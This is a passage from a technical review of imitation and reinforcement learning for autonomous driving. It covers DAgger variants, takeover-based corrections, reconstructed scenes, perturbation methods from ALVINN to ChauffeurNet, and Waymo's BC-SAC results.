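In a simulator, the expert can be a program that labels every frame, and collisions hurt nobody. But Prakash, Behl and colleagues found in *Exploring Data Aggregation in Policy Learning for Vision-based Urban Autonomous Driving* (2020) that these advantages don't remove the imbalance in the data. They started with a policy cloned from ten hours of driving in CARLA and let it drive for about 15 hours per round. They tested it in dense traffic on the NoCrash benchmark.

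Ordinary DAgger got worse. The paper attributes this to the added frames, most of which showed the car driving straight in its lane, so the share of rare situations, such as a pedestrian close ahead, did not grow. The researchers then kept only states in which the policy's braking differed greatly from the expert's, which left about two of the 15 hours in the first round. They also held the training set at ten hours, so that each new correction replaced a random frame of the original driving.

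| Method | Successful trips after rounds 1, 2 and 3, familiar conditions (%) | The same in new weather (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 46, 46, 36 | 41, 39, 38 |
| Only large braking errors | 47, 50, 57 | 25, 47, 27 |
| Only large braking errors, fixed-size training set | 47, 60, 58 | 26, 47, 54 |

Selecting states by braking error worked much better than selecting those where the policy was unsure. In new weather, a policy that started at 40% rose to 57% with the first method and fell to 36% with the second. A scheme that asks the expert only when the policy is unsure may miss failures, because a policy that relies on the wrong cue can be confident and still fail to brake. Kelly and colleagues had better results with uncertainty. Their policy collided about a twelfth as often when it started from states where an ensemble of networks agreed closely. But that policy received seven numbers, such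 as the distance to the next obstacle, so it couldn't overlook a hazard in an image.

The expert also limits what these methods can achieve. Prakash and colleagues' best version combined the policies from all rounds and completed 66% of trips in familiar conditions, while the expert completed only 71%. Some of the failures were traffic jams rather than collisions.

### Learning from takeovers

Companies that test automated cars with safety drivers already collect corrections, because the driver takes over when the car does something wrong. Academic researchers have little access to these recordings, so many of them simulate takeovers instead.

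In *TakeAD*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran a rule-based expert alongside a camera-based policy in CARLA. The expert took control for two seconds whenever it detected a collision risk or its steering differed from the policy's by more than 0.2. They focused on scenario types where the policy scored badly and collected roughly 6,000 to 8,600 samples per round.

Each round trained the policy in two stages. The first used DAgger, and the second used preferences to adjust the policy to favor the expert's action over the policy's own most likely action. The next table shows one round on the Bench2Drive benchmark.

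| Training after cloning | Driving score | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.82 | 25.35% |
| DAgger only | 63.64 | 29.82% |
| Preferences only | 63.44 | 33.18% |
| DAgger, then preferences | 65.85 | 34.88% |

Liu and colleagues think DAgger alone helped little because imitation makes the right action more likely but doesn't do enough to make the wrong one less likely. This would matter in an emergency if a policy trained on a few examples of braking were still more likely to keep going than to brake.

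After four rounds of both stages, the driving score reached 71.39, and successes on the 60 emergency-braking routes rose from 22 (36.67%) to 34 (56.67%). The expert succeeded on 49. A fifth round brought no further gain. This is some of the most direct evidence that corrections can improve evasive maneuvers, but part of the gain may come from the change of expert. The original policy had learned from Think2Drive, while the corrections came from PDM-Lite, a rule-based program, and policies that imitate rule-based programs tend to do better on these routes.

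The timing of a takeover matters as much as the action. A fixed trigger may hand over control too late for any expert to avoid the crash, and the recording then shows a failed maneuver. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) simulates the car's possible paths and speeds to estimate whether the situation is still solvable, which is close to checking whether u has become large. It also matches the expert's field of view to the policy's, so that the expert doesn't brake for something the policy can't see. The method improved SimLingo, already one of the stronger policies on Bench2Drive, on several closed-loop benchmarks. However, the solvability estimate is approximate, and the simulated maneuvers may not include one that would have worked.

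*Improving While Deployed* (2026) uses real takeovers, in which the human often intervenes late. Suppose the safety driver brakes two seconds after a given frame. The six-second target path for that frame then contains two seconds of the policy's mistake, then four seconds of correction, and plain imitation would teach both. The method adds versions of the path in which the correction starts half a second earlier, a full second earlier, and so on. It also adds alternative paths from the policy itself, in case the takeover was unnecessary.

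At 12 meters per second, each half second by which the correction is moved earlier gives the car 6 more meters in which to respond. But this helps only if the hazard was already visible. If the parked car had not yet moved, the new target would teach the policy to brake for no visible reason, as in the six training pairs from the original recording.

*Learning from Mistakes* (2026) treats the moments before a takeover more cautiously. It trains a driving model that also produces language on takeovers in simulation, and includes the second before each takeover in the training data. The expert wasn't driving during that second, so the method supplies a corrected description but no driving action. The model can then learn to recognize the danger earlier, but whether it also acts earlier depends on how closely its driving follows its words. Other models' paths don't always match their reasoning,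 which gives some reason to doubt that it will.

Most methods of this kind retrain the policy between rounds, so the same mistake can recur until the next version is ready. Guo and colleagues avoided this delay for a robot arm by updating a small correction network while the operator was still working. With two hours of human data, success at plugging in a connector rose from 10.0% to 53.3%, more than with HG-DAgger. Updating this quickly is harder on the road, because few developers would want an untested update to change how a car brakes in traffic.

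### Reconstructed streets

A developer can also let the policy make mistakes in a simulated copy of a real street. Neural reconstruction builds a three-dimensional scene from recorded sensor data and can then produce the images a camera would have captured from a slightly different position. The policy can therefore drift out of its lane in the simulation even if the recorded driver never did.

Rendering these images takes a lot of computation, and *OPTED* (2026) notes that learning by trial and error needs a very large number of steps, each with new images. The paper therefore uses a teacher that needs no images. As in DAgger, the teacher supervises the camera policy in the states that policy reaches, so images must be rendered only for the much smaller number of steps in which the camera policy drives.

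*Lao Siji* (2026) applies the idea to openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. It lets successive versions drive through reconstructed scenes and trains on the states they reach. The policy gets a target path in some of these states and, in others, only penalties for planning to pass within 0.3 meters of a road edge or another road user in its way.

By design, none of this training teaches the car to slow down. The target paths never reduce the planned speed, and the penalties can bend a path but not shorten it. This is because the original model tended to slow to a stop in closed loop, and the benchmark penalizes slow driving. The corrections can therefore teach the policy to recover its lane or steer around an obstacle, but it has to learn emergency braking from the original human data.

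The nuPlan part of the training also keeps only states within 4 meters of the recorded path, or about one lane's width. This leaves ample room for drift but little for a violent swerve. *SimScale* (2025) also uses reconstructed scenes, but reaches unusual states by deliberately changing the car's path rather than relying on the policy's mistakes. A program then supplies either a path back to the recorded one or a newly planned path.

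An older proposal, *Simulation and Learning for Urban Mobility* (2019), let a policy crash into an obstacle in simulation, analyzed the accident and generated many paths that would have avoided it. The retrained policy could steer around the other vehicle and continue to its target. One round of this method produced more varied data than a round of DAgger, which records the expert's actions only along the path the policy took.

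### Why asking may not help in the worst case

Rajaraman and colleagues proved that querying an expert can't beat behavior cloning in the worst case. Their lower bound on the performance gap between learner and expert, described earlier, also applies to a learner that drives and may ask the expert about every state it visits, because it still can't ask about states it hasn't reached. Behavior cloning already achieves that rate when the expert is deterministic.

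Emergencies caused by other road users are equally rare in the data whether the expert drives or corrects the learner, because neither affects when another car pulls out. Suppose one drive in 100 contains such an emergency, and there are 1,000 equally common kinds. In 10,000 drives, about 100 emergencies will cover about 95 kinds. If nothing carries over between kinds, the policy will be unprepared for about 90% of future emergencies.

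Foster and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for more general policies. Under the conditions that let cloning avoid quadratic growth, their bound for DAgger is proportional to uT/n for n drives, compared with T/n for cloning. But they write that the benefits of querying "likely arise in practice" and that current theory is too coarse to explain them.

Real driving has structure that the worst case lacks. Rajaraman and colleagues' proof treats every state as unrelated to the others, but a car that is 40 centimeters off center needs much the same correction on most straight streets, so a few corrections can cover many states. Most steering errors are also easy to recover from, so u is usually small. Real policies also leave the expert's path, so they need to learn how to act there. The kart experiment had all three features, and querying the expert worked where adding more demonstrations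 had not.

Expert corrections are less useful for emergencies. Some of what a policy learns from one car pulling out should carry over to the next, but each time the policy can respond too late for the expert to correct it. A developer who wants more corrections than traffic provides has to stage emergencies, and the policy then learns only maneuvers that the expert can perform.

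## Synthesized perturbations from ALVINN to ChauffeurNet

Examples of recovery are easier to create than examples of emergencies. Software can apply a *perturbation*, a deliberate change to the car's recorded position, heading or steering, and then work out how the car should get back, so developers don't have to wait for a policy to drift and then ask an expert what to do. Researchers have done this since the earliest learned driving systems. In 2018, Waymo's ChauffeurNet extended the method to examples in which the car hits something or leaves the road.

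### Shifted road images in ALVINN

ALVINN steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. *ALVINN* describes the first version, which Pomerleau trained on simulated road images. Generating 1,200 images took about six hours of computing, and simulating busier roads would have required a much more elaborate program. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes his later switch to live camera images. A person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour, and the network learned to imitate the steering in about five minutes.

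Pomerleau noticed that someone who drives down the middle of the road never shows the network how to get back to the middle. His software therefore shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, in which the van appeared up to 1.25 meters to one side and turned by up to 6 degrees. For each new image, the software used geometry to calculate the steering direction that would bring the displaced van to the point the person was steering toward, a fixed distance ahead, and used that direction as the label. A variant in Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* used only sideways shifts, seven in each direction in steps of 25 centimeters.

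The network trained on a pool of 200 images, and after each pass 15 new images replaced 15 old ones. In both versions, 14 of the 15 new images showed the van out of place. In the variant with sideways shifts, ten of the discarded images were those the network already predicted best, which kept long straight stretches from crowding out the curves. The other five were chosen at random, because otherwise the pool would have slowly filled with moments when the driver had briefly steered the wrong way.

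The trained network drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, for up to half a mile. But training on shifted images did not prevent it from learning the wrong cue. On a dirt road with a ditch on the right, the network relied mostly on the ditch, and it swerved from side to side when the van drove back the other way. Shifting an image moves the ditch along with the road, so the ditch stayed in the same position relative to the road in every shifted copy.

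Pomerleau trained a separate network on images from a laser range finder to swerve when something was in the way and drive straight otherwise. A fixed rule let the road-following network steer unless the obstacle network called for a sharp turn. Pomerleau was therefore already training recovery and evasion as separate skills, and the shifted road images taught only recovery.

### NVIDIA's side cameras

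In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) used extra cameras to get some of the shifted views. According to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), a later account of the project, the team's first trial used three GoPro cameras attached to the hood of a car with suction cups. The 2016 system had three cameras behind the windshield, and the left and right ones recorded roughly what the center camera would have seen if the car had been off to one side.

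Software produced the intermediate shifts and all the rotations by warping the image from the nearest camera. It drew their sizes at random from a normal distribution with a standard deviation twice what the team had measured in human drivers. The label for each image was the steering that would return the car to the right position and heading within two seconds. Once trained, the network needed only the center camera.

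A model trained on these labels learns gentle corrections. To move half a meter sideways and straighten out within two seconds, a car needs a sideways acceleration of only about 0.5 m/s², first in one direction and then in the other. The 100-Car data used a sideways acceleration of 0.4 g, or about 3.9 m/s², as a guide for identifying near-crashes.

The warping also distorted cars, poles, trees and buildings, because the software had no three-dimensional model of the scene and treated everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away. Bojarski and colleagues found that the distortions were not a big problem for training, which is plausible for a network that follows lanes. The distortions would probably matter more for a network that has to avoid the distorted objects.

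Bojarski and colleagues had collected about 72 hours of driving by March 2016 and trained only on the parts where the driver stayed in a lane. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the network steered about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns onto other roads. If each human takeover lasted six seconds, as the team assumed in its simulations, that is one takeover every five minutes. The network also drove 10 miles of highway without a takeover. The team did not report a comparison with a network trained without the shifted images, so these drives don't show how much the images contributed. The network controlled only the steering, so it could not brake.

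In a simulator, a developer can put a second camera anywhere. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023) describes one in CARLA that moves up to 1 meter sideways and turns up to 5 degrees. The labels are the original waypoints in the center of the lane, as seen from the displaced camera, rather than recovery paths, and the controller steers the car toward them. The paper notes that the network trains to recover only from errors within the range of the perturbations.

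### Noise in the expert's steering

A shifted image shows a car in a position the expert never had to correct. Another method disturbs the steering while the expert drives, so the expert has to correct a real drift. The training data includes only the expert's own steering, so the policy learns the correction but not the disturbance.

Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, started with three cameras, as NVIDIA had, but found that the policies were not robust enough. They then added steering noise to part of their data. A human drove for two hours in CARLA, with noise during about 12 minutes. The team also trained a one-fifth-scale truck on two hours of remote-controlled driving in a residential area.

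| Measure | With noise | Without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Successful trips, training town | 88% | 56% |
| Successful trips, new town | 64% | 22% |
| Human interventions per run, truck | 0.67 | 8.67 |
| Missed turns, truck | 0% | 24.4% |

This is strong evidence that a small number of recoveries can greatly improve a cloned policy. The truck results are averages of only three runs, but the difference is large and matches the simulation. However, the human driver found it exhausting to drive with the noise.

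Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, the paper that introduced the simulator, give the exact form of the noise. It is a triangular pulse that rises steadily and then falls:

s(t) = σ · γ · max(0, 1 − |2(t − t₀)/τ − 1|)

Here t₀ is the start of the pulse, τ its duration, σ its direction (+1 or −1) and γ its height. A pulse starts with a probability of 0.1 in each second of driving, lasts between half a second and two seconds, and has a height of 0.15 on a steering scale from −1 to 1. A smooth pulse makes the car drift gradually, as a badly trained policy would, whereas independent noise in every frame would partly cancel out.

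The paper's results suggest that this noise helped with lane keeping more than with avoiding collisions. In traffic in the training town, the cloned policy strayed into the opposite lane once every 33.4 kilometers, compared with once every 10.2 kilometers for a conventional system with separate perception and planning. But the cloned policy hit another vehicle every 3.3 kilometers, compared with 16.4 for the conventional system, and a pedestrian every 6.4 kilometers, compared with 18.9. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that braking or swerving for a pedestrian was rare in the training data. The two systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the noise.

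Codevilla and colleagues injected similar pulses of noise into the expert's steering 20% of the time when collecting data for the NoCrash experiment. A lack of recoveries in the log therefore can't explain the policies' collisions in dense traffic.

How large should the noise be? Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, match it to the errors that the trained policy is likely to make:

1. The expert performs the task with some initial noise.
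2. Training produces a policy from the data so far.
3. Software measures how much the policy's actions differ from the expert's in the recorded states. It gives the noise the same pattern and scales it to a guess of the final policy's error.
4. The expert performs the task again with the new noise, and the process repeats.

If the policy's steering typically differs from the expert's by 0.02, for example, the noise should be about that large. The expert then visits states like those the policy will reach, but the policy never drives during data collection. On a simulated humanoid, DART's noise lowered the expert's total reward by 5%, whereas DAgger had to run policies that earned 80% less than the expert. When four people taught a real robot to grasp objects in clutter, DART improved performance over behavior cloning by 62% on average.

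Laskey and colleagues also explain that noise is useless if the policy can represent the expert exactly and has enough data, because such a policy makes no errors to recover from. Their analysis assumes that the noise doesn't change how the expert acts, which they admit may not hold for people.

### Why noisy demonstrations limit compounding errors

As Simchowitz and colleagues showed, no method that learns only from ordinary demonstrations can rule out exponential error growth if the system is unstable without the expert. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2025 that a change to the demonstrations can. In their method, the expert performs half the demonstrations normally and half with random noise added to its actions, and the data records the action that the expert intended. The resulting policy satisfies

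trajectory error ≤ constant · (T / σ²) · training error

where σ is now the size of the noise and both errors are sums of squares. The error can grow only in proportion to T, and the expert has to provide data only once.

The noise works because it affects the car in the same way as a policy's mistakes. Steering noise and steering errors, for example, can both push the car sideways or turn its heading. The noise spreads the data most in the directions where small errors grow fastest. The demonstrations therefore need to cover only the states that errors in the policy's actions are likely to lead to.

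The lane example helps explain the factor of 1/σ². The policy has to learn how strongly the expert corrects an offset. If its steering is wrong by e when the car is σ off center, its correction per meter may be wrong by e/σ, which squares to e²/σ². In a log where the car is never more than a centimeter off center, a policy could steer away from the center and still have only a tiny steering error. With offsets of 30 centimeters, the same mistake would produce a much larger error.

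Demonstrations without noise are also necessary, because constant disturbances slightly change the expert's average course. Zhang and colleagues prove that a policy trained only on noisy demonstrations can have an error that more data cannot remove. Using both kinds of demonstration allows the noise to be larger. In their tests on a simulated running robot, this simple method did about as well as DAgger and DART, while training on the noisy actions instead of the intended ones gave very poor results.

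The theorem assumes that the expert reliably recovers from disturbances, and that the expert's actions and the system's response change smoothly with the state. Emergency driving may violate the smoothness assumption. A driver 20 meters from a car that pulls out may brake as hard as possible, while one slightly further back may change lanes. The theorem also covers only errors that enter through the policy's own actions, not emergencies that other road users cause.

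### ChauffeurNet's view from above

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) wanted to train a policy to drive a real car without using DAgger or reinforcement learning. They found that behavior cloning alone was not enough, because the cloned policy could get stuck behind or hit a car parked on a narrow street when there was room to pass.

ChauffeurNet doesn't receive camera images. A separate perception system finds the other road users, and software draws the scene from above as a set of images. Each image is 400 by 400 pixels at 20 centimeters per pixel, so it covers 80 by 80 meters, including 64 meters ahead of the car. The images show:

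- the road map, the speed limits and the intended route
- the traffic lights and the other road users, drawn as boxes, over the past second
- the car's own box and a trail of its positions over the past eight seconds

The network predicts ten positions 0.2 seconds apart, so it plans two seconds ahead. It also predicts the car's heading and speed at each step, along with a map of the pixels the car is likely to cover. A controller turns the path into steering and braking.

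This design makes perturbations easy because the software can show the car half a meter to the left by redrawing the scene, without the distortion that NVIDIA had to accept.

The training data came from about 60 days of continuous driving. The paper gives the number of examples as 30 million in one place and about 26 million in another; sampling 60 days every 0.2 seconds would produce 25.9 million, which fits the lower number. Bansal and colleagues left out long stops, and also highway driving, because a 64-meter view is too short at high speed. They also rotated each training scene by up to 25 degrees so that the network would not learn to favor driving straight up the image.

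### Moving the car half a meter

The software makes a perturbed example from a recorded stretch of driving in five steps:

1. It keeps the start and end of the recorded path fixed.
2. It moves the midpoint, which is the car's current position, by a random distance of up to 0.5 meters forward or back and up to 0.5 meters to either side.
3. It turns the car's heading there by a random angle of up to π/3, or 60 degrees, in either direction.
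4. It fits a smooth path through the start, the new midpoint and the end. The first half of the path shows the car going off course, and the second half brings it back.
5. It discards the path if any part curves too sharply to be practical.

Step 5 probably removes many of the largest turns. A car that is 60 degrees off course at 12 meters per second and has to straighten out within 12 meters would need a sideways acceleration of about 12.5 m/s², more than ordinary tires can provide.

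The network then trains to predict the second half of the path. Its input also includes the first half, as the trail of past positions, so too many perturbed examples might teach it to drift off course. Each one therefore counts only a tenth as much as a real example. Pomerleau used 14 shifted images for every real one, but his network received only one image at a time, so it could not learn to continue a drift.

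Bansal and colleagues deliberately keep perturbed paths that hit another road user or leave the road. These paths provide the only examples of collisions, since the log contains no real ones.

### Penalties for collisions and leaving the road

Training on a path that ends in a collision would be harmful if the network only learned to imitate it. ChauffeurNet therefore has additional losses that depend on the scene instead of the expert's path. The collision loss at each predicted step is

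L_collision = (1 / WH) · Σ B(x, y) · Obj(x, y)

The sum runs over all the pixels in an image of W by H pixels. B is the predicted probability that the car covers a pixel, and Obj is 1 where another road user was at that moment and 0 elsewhere. The loss is positive whenever the car's predicted box overlaps somebody else's. The on-road loss has the same form:

L_onroad = (1 / WH) · Σ B(x, y) · (1 − Road(x, y))

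Here Road is 1 on the road and 0 off it, so this loss penalizes any part of the box that leaves the road.

If the network trained only on recorded driving, both losses would soon have little effect. The expert didn't hit anything or leave the road, so once the network's predictions are close to the expert's path, there is hardly any overlap with obstacles or off-road areas to penalize. Perturbed examples keep the losses active. If the fitted path clips a parked car, for example, the imitation loss pulls the prediction toward the collision while the collision loss pushes it away.

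A third loss penalizes any part of the car's bounding box that lies outside a strip along the target path, whatever the car's speed. Two more losses train the network to predict where other road users will go and which parts of the scene are road, because features that help with these tasks may also help with driving.

The collision loss depends on the area of overlap, regardless of how much harm the collision would cause. A car 4.5 meters long and 2 meters wide covers about 225 pixels, but a pedestrian in a box 60 centimeters square covers only nine. Hitting the pedestrian therefore adds at most 9/160,000 to the loss at that step. Clipping a parked car along a strip 40 centimeters wide and 2 meters long covers 20 pixels and adds more than twice as much.

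### Two kinds of dropout

To discourage copycat behavior, Bansal and colleagues remove the trail of past positions from half of the training examples and leave only the car's current position. In those examples, the network has to predict the driver's actions from other cues in the scene.

*Imitation dropout* sets the weight of all the imitation losses to zero for a random half of the examples, leaving only the losses based on the scene. If a perturbed path in one of these examples hits a parked car, nothing rewards the network for matching the recorded speed and position through the collision.

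Bansal and colleagues compared this with halving the weight of the imitation losses on every example. Averaged over the data, the two objectives are identical, because half of the examples at full weight count as much as all of them at half weight. Any difference in the results must come from how training proceeds or from chance variation between runs.

### Results in 20 scenarios each

ChauffeurNet compares five models, each adding one feature to the last, in closed-loop simulation. All five handled simple situations such as stop signs, red lights and ordinary lane following well. The table shows two harder tests with 20 scenarios each.

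| Model | Recovered after leaving the lane center | Collided with a parked car |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, with past motion dropped out | 0% | About half |
| Adds perturbed paths | 50% | About half |
| Adds the scene-based losses | 50% | About half |
| Halves the weight of imitation | 100% | About half |
| Uses imitation dropout instead (full model) | 100% | 10% |

In the recovery test, the car approached a curve from different positions, angles and speeds. The cloned model never recovered, despite training on 60 days of driving. Adding perturbed paths alone to the training data let the model recover in half of the cases, those with lower starting speeds. The perturbed data was the only difference between these two models, so this is direct evidence that the lack of recoveries in the training data caused the failures. The last two models each recovered in all 20 runs, but their true failure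 rate could still be as high as about 14%.

In the parked-car test, the model had to pass a car parked at the side of a two-way street, at four locations and five starting speeds. The cloned model sometimes got stuck behind the parked car instead of hitting it. The full model collided in two of the 20 scenarios, and Bansal and colleagues note that at the highest speeds there may not have been enough time to steer around the car.

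The full model's advantage here is hard to explain, since the model with halved imitation weight had the same objective on average. Codevilla and colleagues later found that changing the random seed could greatly change a cloned policy's success rate. We would need several training runs of each ChauffeurNet model to know whether imitation dropout caused the advantage.

In a third test, the car came up behind a slower one that kept a constant speed. Some models stopped completely and stayed there. When the difference in speed was largest, most models couldn't stop in time and collided. In these cases, halving the imitation weight worked better than dropout. In the two most extreme scenarios, the full model tried to pass the slow car and grazed the left edge of the road. Less imitation seems to have made the model more likely to steer around things, which helped with a parked car but not with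 a moving one.

The team also tested whether the full model responded to the right causes. They ran 20 scenarios with and without a stop sign, and 20 with and without other vehicles, keeping everything else the same. The model behaved correctly in all of them. This kind of intervention can expose causal confusion, but only for the two causes the team changed.

The ranking reversed in open-loop tests on 10,000 examples of ordinary expert driving, where the cloned model's predictions were closer to the recorded path than the full model's. But on perturbed examples, the cloned model had larger errors than the same model trained with perturbations.

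Finally, Waymo replaced the planner in one of its cars with the full model. The car stopped at stop signs, made turns and drove for long periods without leaving its path. Bansal and colleagues present these drives as videos and do not report a failure rate.

### What half a meter can teach

ChauffeurNet perturbs only the learner's own car and leaves everyone else's motion as recorded. These perturbations are enough to teach a policy to return to its lane, and they also create collisions with things the driver passed closely, such as parked cars. They do much less to teach it to respond to hazards that appear suddenly.

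In the parked-car recording, the driver brakes at 6 m/s². If the software moves the car half a meter forward as the braking starts, the car must brake at about 6.3 m/s² to reach the same speed by the same point. At 12 meters per second, the car covers that half meter in about 0.04 seconds. A policy that responds half a second late is 6 meters further along, where perturbations of this size provide no training examples.

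Larger perturbations would not be a simple solution. All of these methods, from ALVINN on, treat the recorded path as correct and only work out how to rejoin it. That is reasonable for a car slightly off center, but a car 6 meters too far forward can't rejoin the path by braking, and the recording doesn't show whether there was room to swerve or what the other drivers would have done.

The perturbed examples also depend on what happened in the log. If nobody pulled out in front of the car during a stretch of driving, nobody does in the perturbed versions either. ChauffeurNet's log probably contains few near-crashes, and copying them with the car shifted half a meter to one side adds little variety.

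The collision loss may help somewhat more. In a recorded emergency, if the policy predicts continuing at full speed, its predicted position overlaps the car that pulled out, and the loss penalizes this even without a perturbation. The imitation loss ignores whether an error would cause a collision. But the collision loss adds this signal only in the few emergencies in the log, and only for collisions within the next two seconds.

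None of the reported tests included a sudden hazard. The parked car stood still, and the slow car kept a constant speed. ChauffeurNet's results are therefore good evidence for recovery, moderate evidence for avoiding stationary obstacles, and almost no evidence for emergency braking.

Bansal and colleagues reported that the model's short view made it hard to merge at T-junctions or turn off fast roads, and that it could not handle U-turns or dead ends. It sometimes got stuck at low speed, planned turns that were too wide to drive, or became too aggressive in new and rare situations. They wrote that it was "not yet fully competitive with motion planning approaches". They expected that a policy would need to explore in simulation, perhaps with reinforcement learning, to handle rare and highly interactive situations.

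### Perturbation up to 2026

Later systems apply similar perturbations to camera-based policies. *RAP* (2025) shifts the recorded path sideways and along the road, adds random noise, and redraws the scene from the new position with simple three-dimensional shapes. *SimScale* also perturbs the car's path, but it moves the other vehicles by a car-following rule, so they respond to the perturbed car instead of repeating their recorded motion. This avoids some unrealistic collisions but doesn't create new emergencies, because the other vehicles only react sensibly.

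*RAP* also trains on scenes from the positions of other road users, using their recorded paths as targets. If a fleet car records another driver braking for a pedestrian, that driver's response could become a training example. This would increase the number of evasive maneuvers in the data, but probably not their share, because the other drivers mostly cruise too.

Robotics researchers have revisited what the recovery path should look like. Park and Lee (2026), in *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, perturb a robot's measured position and train only the later part of its predicted movement to match the demonstration, so the network is free to choose how to get back. In ChauffeurNet, a smooth curve specifies the whole return, while with the displaced cameras in CARLA, the controller determines it. Park and Lee's method made several types of policy more robust on 51 simulated manipulation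 tasks without new expert data.

Imitation-trained planners still have trouble with persistent disturbances, even though many now train on perturbed states. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu et al., 2026) tested planners in simulation while adding errors to their steering and acceleration. Some errors were independent at each step, and others lasted around half a second, like a gust of crosswind. With the longer errors, the imitation-trained planners kept drifting. CaRL, a planner trained with reinforcement learning, lost at most 8% of its score. The imitation-trained planners may drift because a perturbed training example displaces the car only once, whereas a crosswind keeps pushing it while it recovers.

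To teach a planner to respond to hazards, a developer has to change what the other road users do. The planner PLUTO trains on scenes altered in this way, according to *Plan-R1* (2025), which compares PLUTO's training to adding or removing road users and obstacles. On interPlan, the benchmark with added hazards, PLUTO scored 57.74, ahead of Diffusion Planner at 50.07 and PlanTF at 47.72. *Plan-R1* says this is expected because interPlan alters its scenes in much the same way. The planners also differ in other ways, so the altered scenes may not explain the whole gap. PLUTO still failed on most emergency-braking routes in *Bench2Drive-Plan*, as did the other imitation-trained planners.

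## Training on simulated emergencies with rewards

Imitation needs a source for the right action, such as a human driver, an expert program or a formula for rejoining the recorded path. In *reinforcement learning*, the policy instead drives in simulation and receives a *reward*, a number that depends on what happens. If it hits the car that pulls out, it loses reward, and training makes the actions that led to the crash less likely. The policy can eventually learn to avoid collisions without a human demonstration.

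Unlike the cloning loss, a reward can also account for how serious a mistake is. In the earlier example of 100 scenes that look alike, a large enough penalty for missing the one emergency teaches the policy to brake in all of them, or to slow down beforehand if it has time. ChauffeurNet's collision loss also penalized crashes, but only in paths predicted from recorded or perturbed scenes, and the model never drove during training.

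### Adding a reward to cloning

Many researchers keep the imitation objective and add a reward to it. Training then maximizes

J = E_sim[Σₜ γᵗ · rₜ] + λ · E_log[ln πθ(a | o)]

The first term is the expected total reward when the policy drives in simulation, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The second is the usual cloning objective on recorded pairs of observation o and action a, and λ sets its weight. Both terms guide the policy in states the recordings cover, but only the reward guides it in states they don't.

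*Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), a Waymo paper, was an early large test of this objective. Its method, BC-SAC, combines behavior cloning with an existing algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic. One network, the critic, learns to predict how much reward will follow an action. The policy learns to choose actions with high predicted reward, and it gets one imitation update after every eight of these reward-based updates.

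The data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. The policy received the positions of other vehicles, the road layout, the traffic lights and the route, so the experiment doesn't test whether a policy can detect a hazard in camera images. All other road users repeated their recorded movements.

The reward depends on only two distances, to the nearest vehicle and to the edge of the road. Each has a margin of 1 meter by default, so the policy starts to lose reward before it touches anything. This worked better than a reward that penalizes only the failure. Close passes are also much more common than crashes, which eases the problem Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues described, that accidents are too rare to provide a steady signal. The reward leaves out traffic rules and comfort, which the policy has to learn by imitation.

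BC-SAC's discount factor (γ = 0.92) may limit what it can learn about emergencies. If the simulation runs at 15 steps per second, like the recordings, a collision two seconds away counts only about 8% as much as an immediate one, so training does little to encourage early braking.

### BC-SAC's results

The Waymo team compared four methods:

- **BC** is ordinary behavior cloning.
- **MGAIL** is the closed-loop imitation method from Bronstein and colleagues' experiment, which has no explicit penalty for collisions.
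- **SAC** uses only the reward.
- **BC-SAC** uses both the reward and imitation.

They trained each method on the full log, on the hardest 10% of segments and on the hardest 1%, ranked by the difficulty model described earlier. The table shows the percentage of test segments in which the car hit something or left the road, averaged over three training runs. Route progress is the distance the car covered relative to the human driver.

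| Method | Trained on | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | Full test set | Route progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | Full log | 9.74 | 6.72 | 5.14 | 4.35 | 99.00 |
| MGAIL | Full log | 7.28 | 4.22 | 3.40 | 2.48 | 99.55 |
| SAC | Full log | 5.29 | 4.64 | 4.12 | 6.66 | 77.82 |
| BC-SAC | Full log | 3.72 | 2.88 | 2.64 | 3.35 | 95.26 |
| BC | Hardest 10% | 5.79 | 3.45 | 2.71 | 3.64 | 98.06 |
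| MGAIL | Hardest 10% | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.45 | 96.57 |
| SAC | Hardest 10% | 4.33 | 4.11 | 3.66 | 5.60 | 71.05 |
| BC-SAC | Hardest 10% | 2.59 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 2.81 | 87.63 |
| BC | Hardest 1% | 7.66 | 7.84 | 6.63 | 6.85 | 94.10 |
| MGAIL | Hardest 1% | 4.24 | 3.16 | 2.74 | 3.79 | 93.10 |
| SAC | Hardest 1% | 4.15 | 3.87 | 3.46 | 5.98 | 75.63 |
| BC-SAC | Hardest 1% | 3.61 | 2.96 | 2.69 | 3.38 | 75.00 |

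Some methods fail more often on the full test set than on the hardest half, probably because the full set comes from a different collection of recordings than the three harder sets.

After training on the hardest 10%, BC-SAC failed on 2.59% of the hardest test segments. That is 38% fewer failures than MGAIL (4.21%), which is the paper's headline figure, and 55% fewer than ordinary cloning (5.79%). About half of the total reduction came with the switch from BC to MGAIL, which exposes the policy to the results of its own driving, and the other half came with the reward.

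On the full test set, however, MGAIL had a lower failure rate than BC-SAC (2.45% compared with 2.81%). The reward also made the car slower. Route progress fell from 98% with cloning to 88% with BC-SAC, and a car that covers less ground has fewer chances to hit anything. In a separate test, adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance with little loss of safety, so the slowdown may be partly avoidable.

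Cloning trained only on the hardest 1% of the training data failed on 7.66% of the hardest test segments, a higher rate than when it was trained on the hardest 10%. On every easier test set, it did worse than cloning trained on the full log. BC-SAC's failure rates rose much less with the same small training set, but its route progress fell to 75% and varied widely between runs. A reward seems to reduce the need for demonstrations of safe driving more than for demonstrations of normal driving.

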